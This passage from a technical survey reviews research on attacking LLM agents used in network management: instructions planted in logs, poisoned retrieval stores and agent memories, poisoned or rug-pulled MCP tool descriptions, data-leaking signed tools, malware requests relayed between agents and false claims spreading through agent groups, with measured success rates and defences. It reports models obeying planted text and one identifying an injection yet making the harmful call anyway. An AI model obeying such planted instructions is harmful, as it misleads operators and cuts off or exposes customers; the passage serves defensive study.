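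Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in 19.4% of the attack trials it ran a different command that the test classed as dangerous. It ran no dangerous commands after reading the harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on hostile ones (15.6%), so an agent like that needs limits on its actions even if nobody attacks it.

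The instruction to report without fixing anything added no expense and worked well for seven of the eight models. But Shah counted only commands, so the count would miss an assistant that obeyed the instruction but repeated the attacker's remedy as a recommendation in its report to an engineer.

The cloud providers' filters again missed almost all of the 32 attacks. Microsoft's detected one and Google's detected none, although both flagged the same text once Shah had removed the timestamps and other log formatting around it.

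### A model that can only advise

Taking away an agent's tools doesn't protect the person who reads its output. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave security logs to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to label each event, summarise it or recommend a response. The model couldn't run commands or call tools. Each test condition contained 120 records of attacks, such as attempts to inject database commands, and each record also contained text meant to mislead the model.

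Telling the model to ignore its instructions never made it label an attack harmless. False claims of authority, such as a note that seemed to come from the security team, worked better, as did imitating the end of the log and adding a false conclusion. The table shows how often each method succeeded on the task where it worked best, and the average over all tasks and four kinds of attack.

| Defence | False authority, labels | False end of log, summaries | Average |
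|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 27% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17% |
| Marked fields, suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 27% | 13% |
| Marked fields, fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 12% |

Marking the fields helped much more when the model chose labels than when it wrote summaries. A fixed set of answers limits what the model can write, but the model still reads the attacker's text before choosing one.

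Most of the misleading summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Few explicitly called it harmless, so software that checked only for a wrong label would have missed almost all of them.

A diagnosis agent without write access could mislead an operator in the same way. It might repeat a log entry's false description of the flood as routine traffic. If the NMS displays the router's counters next to the summary, without passing them through the model, the operator can at least see the contradiction. The size of the effect in a real network is uncertain because Pandey and Bhujang used one small model and artificial logs.

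### Replacing outside text with placeholders

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outside text from telemetry before the agent reads it. Before deployment, the defender attacks the application with a harmless marker in place of the planted text. Any log entry, measurement or request record that contains the marker has a field that outsiders can write to. A language model then drafts a template for each kind of entry. Software tests the template, and an engineer should review it. Once the agent is running, ordinary software matches incoming telemetry against the templates and replaces the fields that outsiders can write to.

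For a router's login log, the result might look like this:

```text
Before: login failed for user (whatever the caller typed) from 192.0.2.50
After:  login failed for user User#12 from 192.0.2.50
```

The same input always gets the same placeholder, so an agent can still see that someone has tried one username 500 times. Engineers can read the original log.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded.

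They then measured normal performance on 12 fault-finding tasks, with three runs of each. The Flash agent with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it. This is reassuring, but the tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong port number. The agent also failed every run of five tasks both with and without the defence, so those tasks could not show a drop in performance.

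Some network tasks depend on free text. A customer's fault report may describe a problem that no counter shows, and an interface description may identify the connected customer. If software replaced the description with the placeholder `Description#4`, a conventional program could look up the customer in the company's records and give the agent a checked account number.

Replacing the whole field with a placeholder is a stronger measure than the phrase removal that Pandey and Bhujang tested. Phrase removal has to recognise an attack, and attackers can adapt to that kind of defence. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test of twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Once the attackers adapted, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time. Rewording an attack doesn't work against replacement, because the software discards the field's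 text whatever it contains.

An attacker could still look for a field without a template. Pasquini and colleagues repeated their original attacks but didn't test an attacker who looks for such a field. They think this attacker is unlikely to find one the defender missed, because the defender can read the application's source code. A network company often can't read its routers' source code, and any software update can add new log messages. The company would have to search for fields without templates again after each update, or withhold any message that matches no template.

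YANG data would be easier to treat than logs because the data model identifies free-text fields such as interface descriptions. The data model doesn't record who can write to a field, so an engineer would have to add that information.

### Poisoned documents in a retrieval store

Sanitising the telemetry doesn't protect the other texts an agent reads. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Efficient Cloud Knowledge Base Search* (2026) describes a telecom operations centre with thousands of documents: suppliers' datasheets, procedures, infrastructure guides and past incident tickets. Engineers search them during outages, when they have little time to question what they find.

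Few people can write to a carefully managed store. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) contrasts such stores, whose sources the company knows in advance, with the open web. But a store that includes incident tickets also takes in text from customers and suppliers, who write part of the tickets. *LLM-Augmented Knowledge Base Construction For Root Cause Analysis* (2026) proposes building a store of network faults, causes and solutions from resolved tickets and earlier reports, with optional human validation. Without that validation, a false explanation in a ticket could become an entry that the agent treats as established knowledge. Bilal and colleagues count tickets, operating guides and chat transcripts among the inputs an attacker might use.

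A poisoned passage must resemble the agent's query closely enough for the software to retrieve it, and must also steer the answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several attacks that aim to do both, some with text that reads naturally.

A flood procedure would be an easy target because the query is predictable. During the attack on 203.0.113.7, the filtering agent will probably search for something like "UDP flood against customer server". If the software copies the five closest passages into the model's input and one of them is planted, that passage is a fifth of the retrieved material, however many documents the store holds. Researchers therefore usually assume that an attacker adds or alters only a few texts, as *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) does.

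There appear to be no experiments with poisoned telecom documents. The nearest evidence comes from *MemoryGraft* (2025), in which ordinary-looking documentation led an agent to store false records of successful past work. A few of these records made up a large share of what the agent later retrieved for related tasks. The agent then took unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation or reusing old results. In a network, such a record might falsely describe engineers stopping earlier floods faster by skipping the simulation.

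### Records that agents write themselves

Many agents keep notes on their work and retrieve them later, so a brief exposure to false content can have lasting effects. If `filter-agent-7` reads a planted log line during a flood and includes the line's advice in the incident record, the next agent can retrieve that advice months after the router has deleted the log.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running on the same language model. They placed misleading text in files, web pages, e-mails and similar material, then measured how often the agents stored it and how often a stored entry influenced an agent in a later session.

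| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stored the planted content | 34% | 67% |
| Stored content influenced a later session | 17% | 65% |

The difference comes from the software around the model. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a tool to do so.

Hermes and OpenClaw differed most on false statements that looked like ordinary facts, such as an invented company policy in a network administration document. Hermes stored 64.5% of these, and 42% of the stored ones influenced a later session, so the whole attack worked about 27% of the time, compared with about 0.5% on OpenClaw.

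Dash and colleagues also tested four injection filters. The best detected 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as an instruction to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like normal content. Retraining the filters on memory attacks did little to improve them. A filter that processes only the text cannot determine whether a company has the policy that the text describes.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how a single planted text affected an agent over longer series of tasks. The experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, with five memory systems and tasks from office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. The text appeared once, in a tool's output during the first task. The table shows the share of task series in which the agent later did what the attacker wanted at least once. For the last column, another language model had improved the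 text for each memory system by trial and error.

| Memory system | Original text | Improved text |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% |

Four of the systems stored some form of the planted instruction in at least 95% of series, so storage was rarely the obstacle. Graphiti's advantage came at retrieval, where it returns short facts about how things are related instead of the full record. Those facts often left out the planted instruction.

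After an agent acted on the planted content, the memory system recorded that action as another example, so a later search could return both the original text and the agent's apparently successful use of it. A network company that found a poisoned incident record would therefore also have to find every record that an agent had written after reading it.

An established memory offered some protection. When each system already held about 50 conversations unrelated to the attacker's subject and the tasks came from several fields, the share of affected series ranged from 0% for Letta to 45% for Memora. This setup may be closer to that of a network company with years of records, although the company's old flood reports, unlike those conversations, would compete directly with a planted one. The study tested no defences.

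### Signatures, versions and source labels

A signed procedure can still contain bad advice. Signing only the original file also doesn't protect the text in a retrieval store from later changes, because the software splits documents into passages and stores each one separately. Someone with access to the store can change a passage while the file's signature remains valid. The company could instead store a cryptographic hash of each passage when an engineer approves the document, sign the list of hashes, and have the retrieval software check each passage against that list before the model reads it.

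Signed documents can also be out of date. For example, last year's procedure for traffic floods might direct traffic to a scrubbing service that the company no longer uses. Its signature would still be valid, so the retrieval software also needs a signed list of current versions.

Signatures help less with records that agents write. If `filter-agent-7` signs its incident report, the signature proves that the agent wrote it, but the agent may have copied the stated cause from text in a stranger's login attempt. *MemForm* (2026) distinguishes four ways to corrupt an agent's memory: changing what it stores, supplying false evidence, influencing which experiences it keeps, and changing the order in which it processes them. Signing each record detects only changes made to a stored record after signing. If the memory kept the three incidents in which a /24 filter worked and dropped the ten in which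 it cut off customers, every remaining record would be genuine and true, but together they would make the filter look safer than it is.

Dash and colleagues recommend recording the origin of each memory entry, so that the retrieval software can hold back entries from untrusted sources. They haven't tested this. For the flood, an entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "record": "incident-118",
  "written_by": "filter-agent-7",
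  "text": "UDP flood against 203.0.113.7. Dropped 198.51.100.0/24.",
  "model_had_read": [
    {"source": "edge-1 interface counters", "outside_text": false},
    {"source": "edge-1 login log", "outside_text": true}
  ],
  "reviewed_by": null
}
```

Conventional software would have to fill in `model_had_read` with everything that entered the model's input before the model wrote the record. The model can't do this reliably because it may not be able to identify which source led to its conclusion. The retrieval software could then withhold any record that depends on outside text until an engineer has reviewed it. If the agent read raw logs, most incident reports would be withheld, which is another reason to replace outside text with placeholders first. The list would also help to find records derived from a poisoned one.

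A weaker option is to give the model the text with a label stating its source. In the test by Pandey and Bhujang, marking fields as untrusted reduced the average success rate from 27% to 17%. Dash and colleagues also labelled the planted text as untrusted in their e-mail, chat and web cases. They don't report these cases separately, so the label's effect is unclear, but it evidently didn't stop the attacks. A label is more useful to ordinary software, which can refuse to pass on the text, than to a model that has to decide how much to trust it.

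*Needle-in-RAG* aims to trace a bad answer to the exact characters in the stored text that caused it. This requires full access to the store and someone to notice and report the bad answer. If the answer led to a wrong filter, the report might come from the customers the filter cut off.

### Keeping outside text away from the choice of action

Some designs are meant to keep hostile text from controlling the agent's actions even after the model has read it. In *AgentVisor* (2026), Ying, Wang and colleagues put a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed tool call and a short structured history of earlier calls. It never receives the raw web pages, e-mails or documents the agent has read, so text planted in them can't reach it directly.

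The checker tests whether the agent's role permits the tool, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient of a message match that request. If a check fails, the checker returns a description of the problem and the agent gets one chance to correct its call.

Ying and colleagues report that attacks succeeded in 0.65% of cases with this design, while useful work fell by 1.45%. The test of text planted in outside content was fairly easy, because six of the seven attack styles succeeded less than 4% of the time even without any defence. The seventh succeeded 45% of the time. All the attacks were hand-written, and none adapted to the checker. The agent also executes its corrected call without a second check, so an attack that influenced the correction would get through.

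In the flood example, such a checker can protect the filter's destination but not its source. The operator's request includes 203.0.113.7, so the checker can reject a filter with any other destination. The request doesn't include a source, because finding it is part of the agent's task, so the checker has no trusted value to compare with 198.51.100.0/24. If the structured history includes the diagnosis agent's answer, the checker may even accept a false source because it matches that answer.

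Conventional software could fill this gap by calculating the source block from the router's traffic records and passing it directly to `drop_udp_flood`. The language model would decide whether to request a filter but couldn't choose the addresses in it. Text planted in a log or a procedure could still cause an unnecessary filter or prevent a necessary one, but it couldn't set which range the filter blocks. Forged source addresses would still make the calculated block wrong, so the company would also need a list of ranges that no agent may block without an operator's approval.

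## Experiments with malicious tools and messages from other agents

Even if software replaces all outside text in the telemetry with placeholders, an agent still reads tool descriptions from tool servers, and requests and answers from other agents. Researchers have tested attacks through both channels, mostly on office, coding and general-purpose agents, so the results below are transferred evidence unless otherwise noted.

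### Three ways to attack through a tool

Yang and colleagues name three threats from tools in their draft on MCP for network management, but they don't propose specific countermeasures.

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts an instruction into a tool's description. The model reads the descriptions of all connected tools before it chooses one, so the attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs. For example, the description of an external simulation tool could contain a false rule about traffic filters, and the filtering agent might follow that rule when it calls `drop_udp_flood` on a different server.

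Rug pulls change a tool after the network company has approved it, and tool shadowing copies the name of a legitimate tool. *MCPGuard* (2025) explains that rug pulls are hard for users to notice because MCP software doesn't have to sign versions or record changes.

All three threats require the agent to use a server that an attacker controls or has altered. This is plausible in mobile networks because the software that controls the radio equipment already hosts applications from outside suppliers, as *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* describes.

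### Poisoned descriptions on 45 real servers

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) collected 353 tools from 45 working MCP servers and used them in more than 1,300 test cases. In each case, the model received the server's real tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless user request. An attack succeeded if the model called a real tool to follow the instructions in the poisoned tool's description. The researchers recorded which calls the models chose, but not what those calls would have done.

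The researchers tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini. Models rarely refused explicitly, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the malicious instruction. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers didn't count these cases as successes, so the success rates understate how often the tool descriptions influenced the models.

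The most effective attacks changed one of the tool's parameters without changing which tool the model called. They succeeded in 46.7% of cases, compared with 26.7% and 36.7% for the two kinds that made the model call an unrelated tool. A traffic filter is vulnerable to this because a single wrong address can cut off legitimate users. The agent would call `drop_udp_flood`, as the operator expects, but with the wrong source block. The tool's approval check would reject a source that changed after the operator approved it, but it wouldn't help if the poisoned description had already influenced the draft, because the operator would then be approving the wrong source.

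Wang and colleagues also took instructions that another benchmark plants in tool results and put them in tool descriptions instead. Almost none worked, which the researchers attribute to the instructions not specifying when the model should act. Success rates for instructions planted in logs are therefore a poor guide to the risk from tool descriptions.

### Newer models and real tool calls

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026) reports a larger test in which the agents' tool calls were actually carried out. Each agent was connected to a malicious server and to a legitimate one, which offered five tools for handling files and making web requests. One file contained a secret, and a separate server recorded anything sent to the attacker's address. The researchers combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of building an agent, which were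 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and direct use of OpenAI's interface.

The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid trials, counting any call that served the attacker's goal, such as reading the secret file, as a success. A request reached the attacker's address in 8.1% of trials, and the secret arrived in 2.8%. Both of these rates would probably be higher in a real attack, because most of the other successful calls went to tools on the malicious server, which only recorded the call and sent nothing on.

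The choice of model made the largest difference:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 trials and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in ten trials, and in four of them it identified the attack as a prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway. A model can therefore warn of an attack and still carry it out unless other software blocks the call.

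DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in the test by Wang and colleagues and 3.6% in this one, so neither figure would predict its behaviour in a network. Newer models are not always safer. Anthropic's newest models followed far fewer attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed 14.5%, but the rate for Mistral Large 3 was twice that of its predecessor. A network company would have to repeat its own tests whenever it changes the model.

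Better models may also help only against misleading text. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested malicious tools that web pages offer to agents in a browser. Three recent models called the malicious tool in 94% to 100% of trials, on average, when the attack exploited weaknesses in the protocol, but in 0% to 59% when it relied on the tool's description.

The leak that Shaikh and Montaruli measured could happen in a network if the agent could read router configurations and make arbitrary web requests. An agent limited to reading counters and calling `drop_udp_flood` could not send a file to an attacker, though a poisoned description might still lead it to propose a bad filter.

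The framework made little difference. Nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's developers, for example, replied that their library was the wrong place for validation, and the maintainers of MCP's own software left the review of tool calls to the application. In practice, the network company has to do these checks itself.

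### Duplicate names and changed definitions

The Pydantic AI framework refuses to register two tools with the same name. This blocked all 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a legitimate name, and mainly explains the framework's lower attack success rate of 16.6%. However, the agent never started in those trials. An attacker who copied the name `drop_udp_flood` could therefore disable the filtering agent just before a flood. Adding the company's own identifier for the server to each tool name prevents the collision without stopping the agent.

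Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a scanner that looks for suspicious descriptions, such as those containing commands, encoded text or more than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. It missed instructions in other languages, instructions phrased as company policy, and attacks that arrived in a tool's results. Six of the nine false alarms occurred because a description legitimately mentioned another tool. Descriptions of network tools may often mention other tools, for instance to recommend a simulation before a change.

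Shaikh and Montaruli recommend pinning as a defense against rug pulls, which means comparing each tool's definition with a stored hash, but they didn't test it. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that suppliers sign each definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client verifies the signature, and the user must approve each new version.

Pinning and signing preserve what the company approved, including any poisoned sentence the reviewer overlooked. The reviewer therefore has to read the full description the model will receive, not a summary on the supplier's website.

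### A signed tool that leaks data

A tool with a harmless description and a valid signature can also contain malicious code. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built such a tool in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. It correctly read text from scanned documents, but a hidden routine kept confidential material from earlier calls and added it to a later request to a server that the tool was allowed to contact.

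They tested the tool against a defence from Meta that limits the files and internet hosts a tool can reach. In its strongest configuration, the defence blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host in every trial, but none of its seven configurations stopped the hidden transfer. In a wider test of 91 malicious variants, a list of permitted hosts stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own host but none of the 20 that used a permitted host.

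Aun and colleagues propose isolating the data instead of judging the code. Their system starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, it makes temporary copies of that process, gives each copy only the data its destination may receive, and deletes the copies afterwards. Malicious code can still run, but no copy holds data that its destination may not receive. The researchers detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives disclosed data in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most LLM agent work.

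A network company could use this kind of isolation for a simulation program that runs on its own computers and contacts the supplier during each run. Without isolation, the program could keep one customer's router configuration and send it out during another customer's simulation. The company would first have to label its data and decide which data each destination may receive. It couldn't use this method for a tool that runs on the supplier's computers. Isolation also wouldn't reveal false results, such as a simulation wrongly reporting that a filter affects no other customers.

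### Requests from another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 models would install malware on the computer they were running on. The agents had access to a command line and instructions to work "efficiently and securely". The malicious request reached them in three ways:

| Origin of the request | Models that ran the malware |
|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
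| A document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

In the last case, one agent read a poisoned document and passed the instruction in it to a second agent, which had command-line access. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and obey requests from them that they would refuse from a person.

The evidence that models obey other agents more readily than users is weak. Only one model, a version of Llama 4, refused the user and obeyed the other agent. A model counted as vulnerable if even one of six prompts worked, so the table doesn't show whether models obeyed agents more often than users. The second agent's instructions may also have contributed to the result, since they said that other agents would call on it to complete operations.

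Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 all resisted a poisoned document when they read it themselves, but ran the malware when another agent passed on the request. Dividing the work between an agent that reads and an agent that acts gave no protection by itself. A network company might divide work in the same way, with a diagnosis agent that reads logs and a filtering agent that changes routers. In all the successful attacks through documents and agents, the user still received a correct answer to the original question, so an operator might not notice the attack.

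The result would apply to the filtering agent if it accepted free text from the diagnosis agent and had a tool as powerful as a command line. With only `drop_udp_flood`, the agent could still request the wrong filter. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often.

### Why an authenticated message can still be false

A token and an encrypted connection can prove that the answer 198.51.100.0/24 came unaltered from the diagnosis agent, but the answer may still be false if the agent copied it from a log line that an attacker planted.

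*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such errors grow. One agent uses another's output as a premise, repetition makes the claim look better supported, and agents store it and reuse it later. Suppose three agents name the same source for the flood because they have read the same login log. Software that counts votes would record three confirmations from one piece of evidence, which a stranger may have written.

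### How a false claim spreads through a group

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in six multi-agent frameworks. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in groups that included a reviewer.

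In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks where a central agent assigns work to the others, a false claim that started with the central agent reached the whole group. When it started with one of the other agents, it reached only 9.7% of the group in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. In the flood example, an error in `coordinator-2` would therefore be more dangerous than the same error in one task agent.

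In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as messages from outside and found that presentation also affected whether the claims spread. A bare claim reached the group's final result in at most 12% of runs, except in one combination of framework and task, where the figure was 47%. When the same kind of claim was presented as company policy or an urgent security matter, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

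Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula similar to those for infectious diseases:

```text
s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π_j (1 − β · s_j(t))]
```

Here, s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the false claim by round t. The product Π runs over all agents j whose output agent i receives. β is the probability that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim passes it on, and δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim after adopting it.

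For a group in which all agents exchange messages, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent that receives the claim from one other agent has a 37% probability of adopting it. If three agents send it, the probability is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. The formula treats each message as a separate chance to persuade, even if all three agents copied the same log line.

A small error initially grows if β · ρ(A) is larger than δ. A is a table of which agent receives whose output, and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue by absolute value, which measures how strongly the connections reinforce each other. In a group of four agents that all read each other's messages, ρ(A) is 3, so β · ρ(A) is 1.11, far above the δ of 0.025. To stop the growth by checking messages alone, the company would have to reduce β from 0.37 to below about 0.008.

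The criterion is less useful for a one-way chain, such as the one by Lopez and colleagues in which one agent writes a configuration, a second validates it and a third sends it. In such a chain ρ(A) is zero, so the criterion predicts no growth, but an error can still travel from one agent to the next. With β = 0.92, the fitted value for layered groups, a false claim by the first agent would have about an 85% chance of reaching the third, even if each agent passed it on only once.

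*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also found that central agents amplify false claims, while a ring, in which agents talk only to their neighbours, limits their spread. Its results on discussion were more encouraging, as the rate at which agents adopted false claims fell from 11.7% in the first round to 8.6% in the second during a coordinated attack with no defence. However, the rate rose from 16.7% to 18.1% when the attack corrupted the agent that judges the others' answers.

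### Checking messages and limiting authority

The defence by Xie and colleagues sits between the agents and splits every message into single claims. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns contradictory claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The company can choose to have new claims labelled with a warning or checked against outside evidence, either for all agents or only for central ones. The defence kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

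A language model makes part of that judgement, so attackers may be able to mislead it too. Network management systems often have the better option of checking claims with ordinary software. If the diagnosis agent claims that the flood comes from 198.51.100.0/24, the software can compare this with the routers' traffic records. It can't check every claim, such as a claim that a customer has agreed to an interruption.

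Typed messages, which have fixed fields with set formats, make such checks easier. The diagnosis agent's answer might be:

```json
{
  "task": "flood-118",
  "source": "198.51.100.0/24",
  "router": "edge-1",
  "from": "14:00",
  "to": "14:05"
}
```

The receiving software can look up the traffic for that router and period before the filtering agent sees the answer. The message also has no field for free text, so the diagnosis agent couldn't use it to pass on an instruction from a poisoned document. Lupinacci and colleagues didn't test this restriction, but their attack between agents depended on free text. If a developer added a "comments" field that the model reads, the diagnosis agent could pass on such an instruction there.

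The company can also reduce an agent's authority at each handover. `coordinator-2` might have permission to add and remove filters on three edge routers. It would give the filtering agent permission to add one filter for 203.0.113.7, and the diagnosis agent permission to read traffic records. If the diagnosis agent asked the filtering agent to change a router, the request would carry only read permission and the tool server would refuse it. The same rule could have stopped the malware in the experiment if the agent that read the document had lacked permission to use the command line. The rule would not stop a false claim that the coordinator accepted and passed on with its own authority.

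Shaikh and Montaruli point to research on permissions that can only shrink as a foundation for safer tools, but add that nobody has yet implemented such permissions for MCP.

### Agents that exhaust the system

An attacker can also disrupt management by giving agents too much to do. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, list loops, very long outputs and excessive retrieval among the ways to use up an agent's quotas or run up its costs, which they call "denial of cash".

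Exhaustion can also happen without an attacker. Yang and colleagues warn that if a client or tool server crashes during an exchange, the other side may wait forever. Every call therefore needs a time limit. Agents with conflicting goals can also keep undoing each other's work. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI* describes this problem in mobile networks that use conventional machine learning, where one application saves energy while another increases performance, and the network swings between the two.

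The same paper reports token use in a network management task, although without an attack. An agent that tested mobile-network software used more than 1.6 million tokens when it retrieved logs through ordinary MCP. A version that filtered and structured the logs first used about 81% fewer tokens and remained accurate. Putting all the logs into the model's input used the fewest tokens, but the input overflowed and every answer was wrong. An attacker who can generate log entries might therefore be able to make an agent expensive to run or useless without planting any instructions.

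Handovers can multiply the work quickly. If every agent passes tasks to three others, one alert leads to 363 further tasks after five levels of handover. A limit of two levels would reduce this to 12. Software can enforce the limit with a counter that drops by one at each handover, provided the model cannot reset it. Routers reduce a packet's hop limit in much the same way to stop it from circulating forever.

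A depth limit doesn't stop thousands of alerts from each starting a new task. To limit the total work, the NMS could combine all alerts about 203.0.113.7 into one incident with a single quota for tasks, tokens and tool calls.

Some loops form through changes to the network rather than messages between agents. For example, the filtering agent might block the flood, and a second agent might treat the drop in traffic as a fault and remove the filter, which lets the flood return. Because the agents never exchange a message, each alert starts with a fresh counter. A limit on changes to the same target, such as Smith and Pai's default maximum of three in 24 hours, would stop this loop.

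Automatic cut-offs need to fail safely. The defence by Xie and colleagues limits how often an agent can resubmit a rejected message. Once an agent reaches the limit, the defence removes claims that contradict confirmed ones and forwards unresolved claims with a warning, so the rest of the work can continue. Xie and colleagues report the success of the defence as a whole, so the limit's contribution is unclear. In a network, an attacker might trigger a cut-off to stop the agents during a traffic flood. The cut-off should therefore leave existing filters in place, alert an operator, and apply to one incident at a time so that other customers' incidents are still handled.

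## Tests of the checks a proposed change must pass

A planted log line, a poisoned tool description or another agent's mistake can lead the filtering agent to draft a bad filter, but the filter harms customers only if a router applies it. Ordinary software can test the filter first, without knowing why the model proposed it. Many experiments on these tests used network tasks, so the evidence is more direct than for the attacks. However, the experiments measured accidental mistakes, not changes that an attacker had designed to pass the checks.

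### What each check can find

| Check | What it examines | An error it can find | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YANG schema validation | types, ranges and required fields | the address 203.0.113.700 | a valid address of the wrong customer |
| Policy rules | proposed values against the company's written rules | a destination wider than /32 | anything that no rule covers |
| Simulation of routing and reachability | where packets would go after the change | a filter that cuts off a neighbouring server | the effect of a recent change that the model of the network lacks |
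| Trial in a digital twin | a running copy of the network | a command that the router's software rejects | harm to customer traffic that the copy doesn't reproduce |
| Staged rollout | measurements from the first real routers | an unexpected loss of traffic | harm to a customer who sends nothing during the trial |
| Confirmed commit | whether a confirmation arrives in time | a change that cuts the NMS off from the router | harm that nobody measures before confirming |

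Schema validation can also check values against each other. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) gives an example in which an agent assigns an IP address to a switch port, Ethernet4. The validator rejects the change because the port is missing from the switch's list of interfaces. The agent then looks up the rule and adds an entry, but the entry is for Ethernet176, and the validator still reports success. The printed example is abridged, so the mismatch may be an editing slip, but a reader who looked only at the validator's result would miss it.

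A valid command can still fail because of the router's current state. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) describes a command that enables the routing protocol OSPF on an interface. The command fails if the interface has no IP address, if the OSPF process doesn't exist, or if another statement conflicts with it. A check that reads only the proposed text can't detect these conditions.

### A filter for 256 addresses

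Suppose the agent proposes dropping all traffic to 203.0.113.0/24, although the flood is hitting only 203.0.113.7. The YANG check and the router's access rules (NACM) accept this filter, because the prefix is valid and the agent is allowed to edit `agent-flood`. A policy rule against destinations wider than /32 would stop the filter, but suppose nobody has written one.

The next check is a simulation. Batfish reads the routers' configuration files and calculates how they would forward packets, before and after the proposed change. Bilal and colleagues write Reach_x(s, t, c) for the statement that traffic of class c from s arrives at t when the network is in state x. If x is the present state and y the state after the change, the destinations that the filter would cut off are:

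```text
lost = { t : Reach_x(edge-1, t, c) and not Reach_y(edge-1, t, c) }
```

If all 256 addresses were reachable from edge-1 before, all 256 are in this set. One is the server under attack, so the filter would cut off 255 unrelated addresses. It would also block legitimate visitors to the server, because the rule has no source or protocol conditions. The same query on ordinary web traffic would return an empty set for the filter that drops only UDP traffic from 198.51.100.0/24 to the one server.

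The result depends on which destinations the query covers. A query about 203.0.113.7 alone would show that the flood no longer arrives, but not whether the change affected the neighbours. The safer query compares all destinations before and after the change, then checks whether each difference was requested.

Comparing the network after every filter with its state before the incident also helps against an agent that blocks the whole /24 with 256 single-address filters. Each filter adds one address to the set that has become unreachable, and the company can set a limit on the total.

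### Two filters that simulation misses

Now suppose the agent proposes the narrow filter, but a hospital in 198.51.100.0/24 sends monitoring data to the same server over UDP. This traffic appears in the hospital's contract but not in the router configurations or policy rules. The simulation correctly predicts that UDP traffic from that block will no longer arrive. The operator asked for that result, so the software doesn't reject the change.

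Stale data can hide a different problem. Suppose the flood has forged source addresses and enters edge-1 through one interface, while real users in 198.51.100.0/24 arrive through another. At 13:00 the simulation software copies the router's configuration, which attaches `agent-flood` only to the first interface. At 13:30 an engineer attaches the same list to the second. A simulation at 14:00 that uses the old copy would show no harm to the real users, but the filter would block their UDP traffic to the server. Fetching the configuration again just before the test would expose this problem, but it would not reveal the hospital's contract.

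### Trials on a copy of the network

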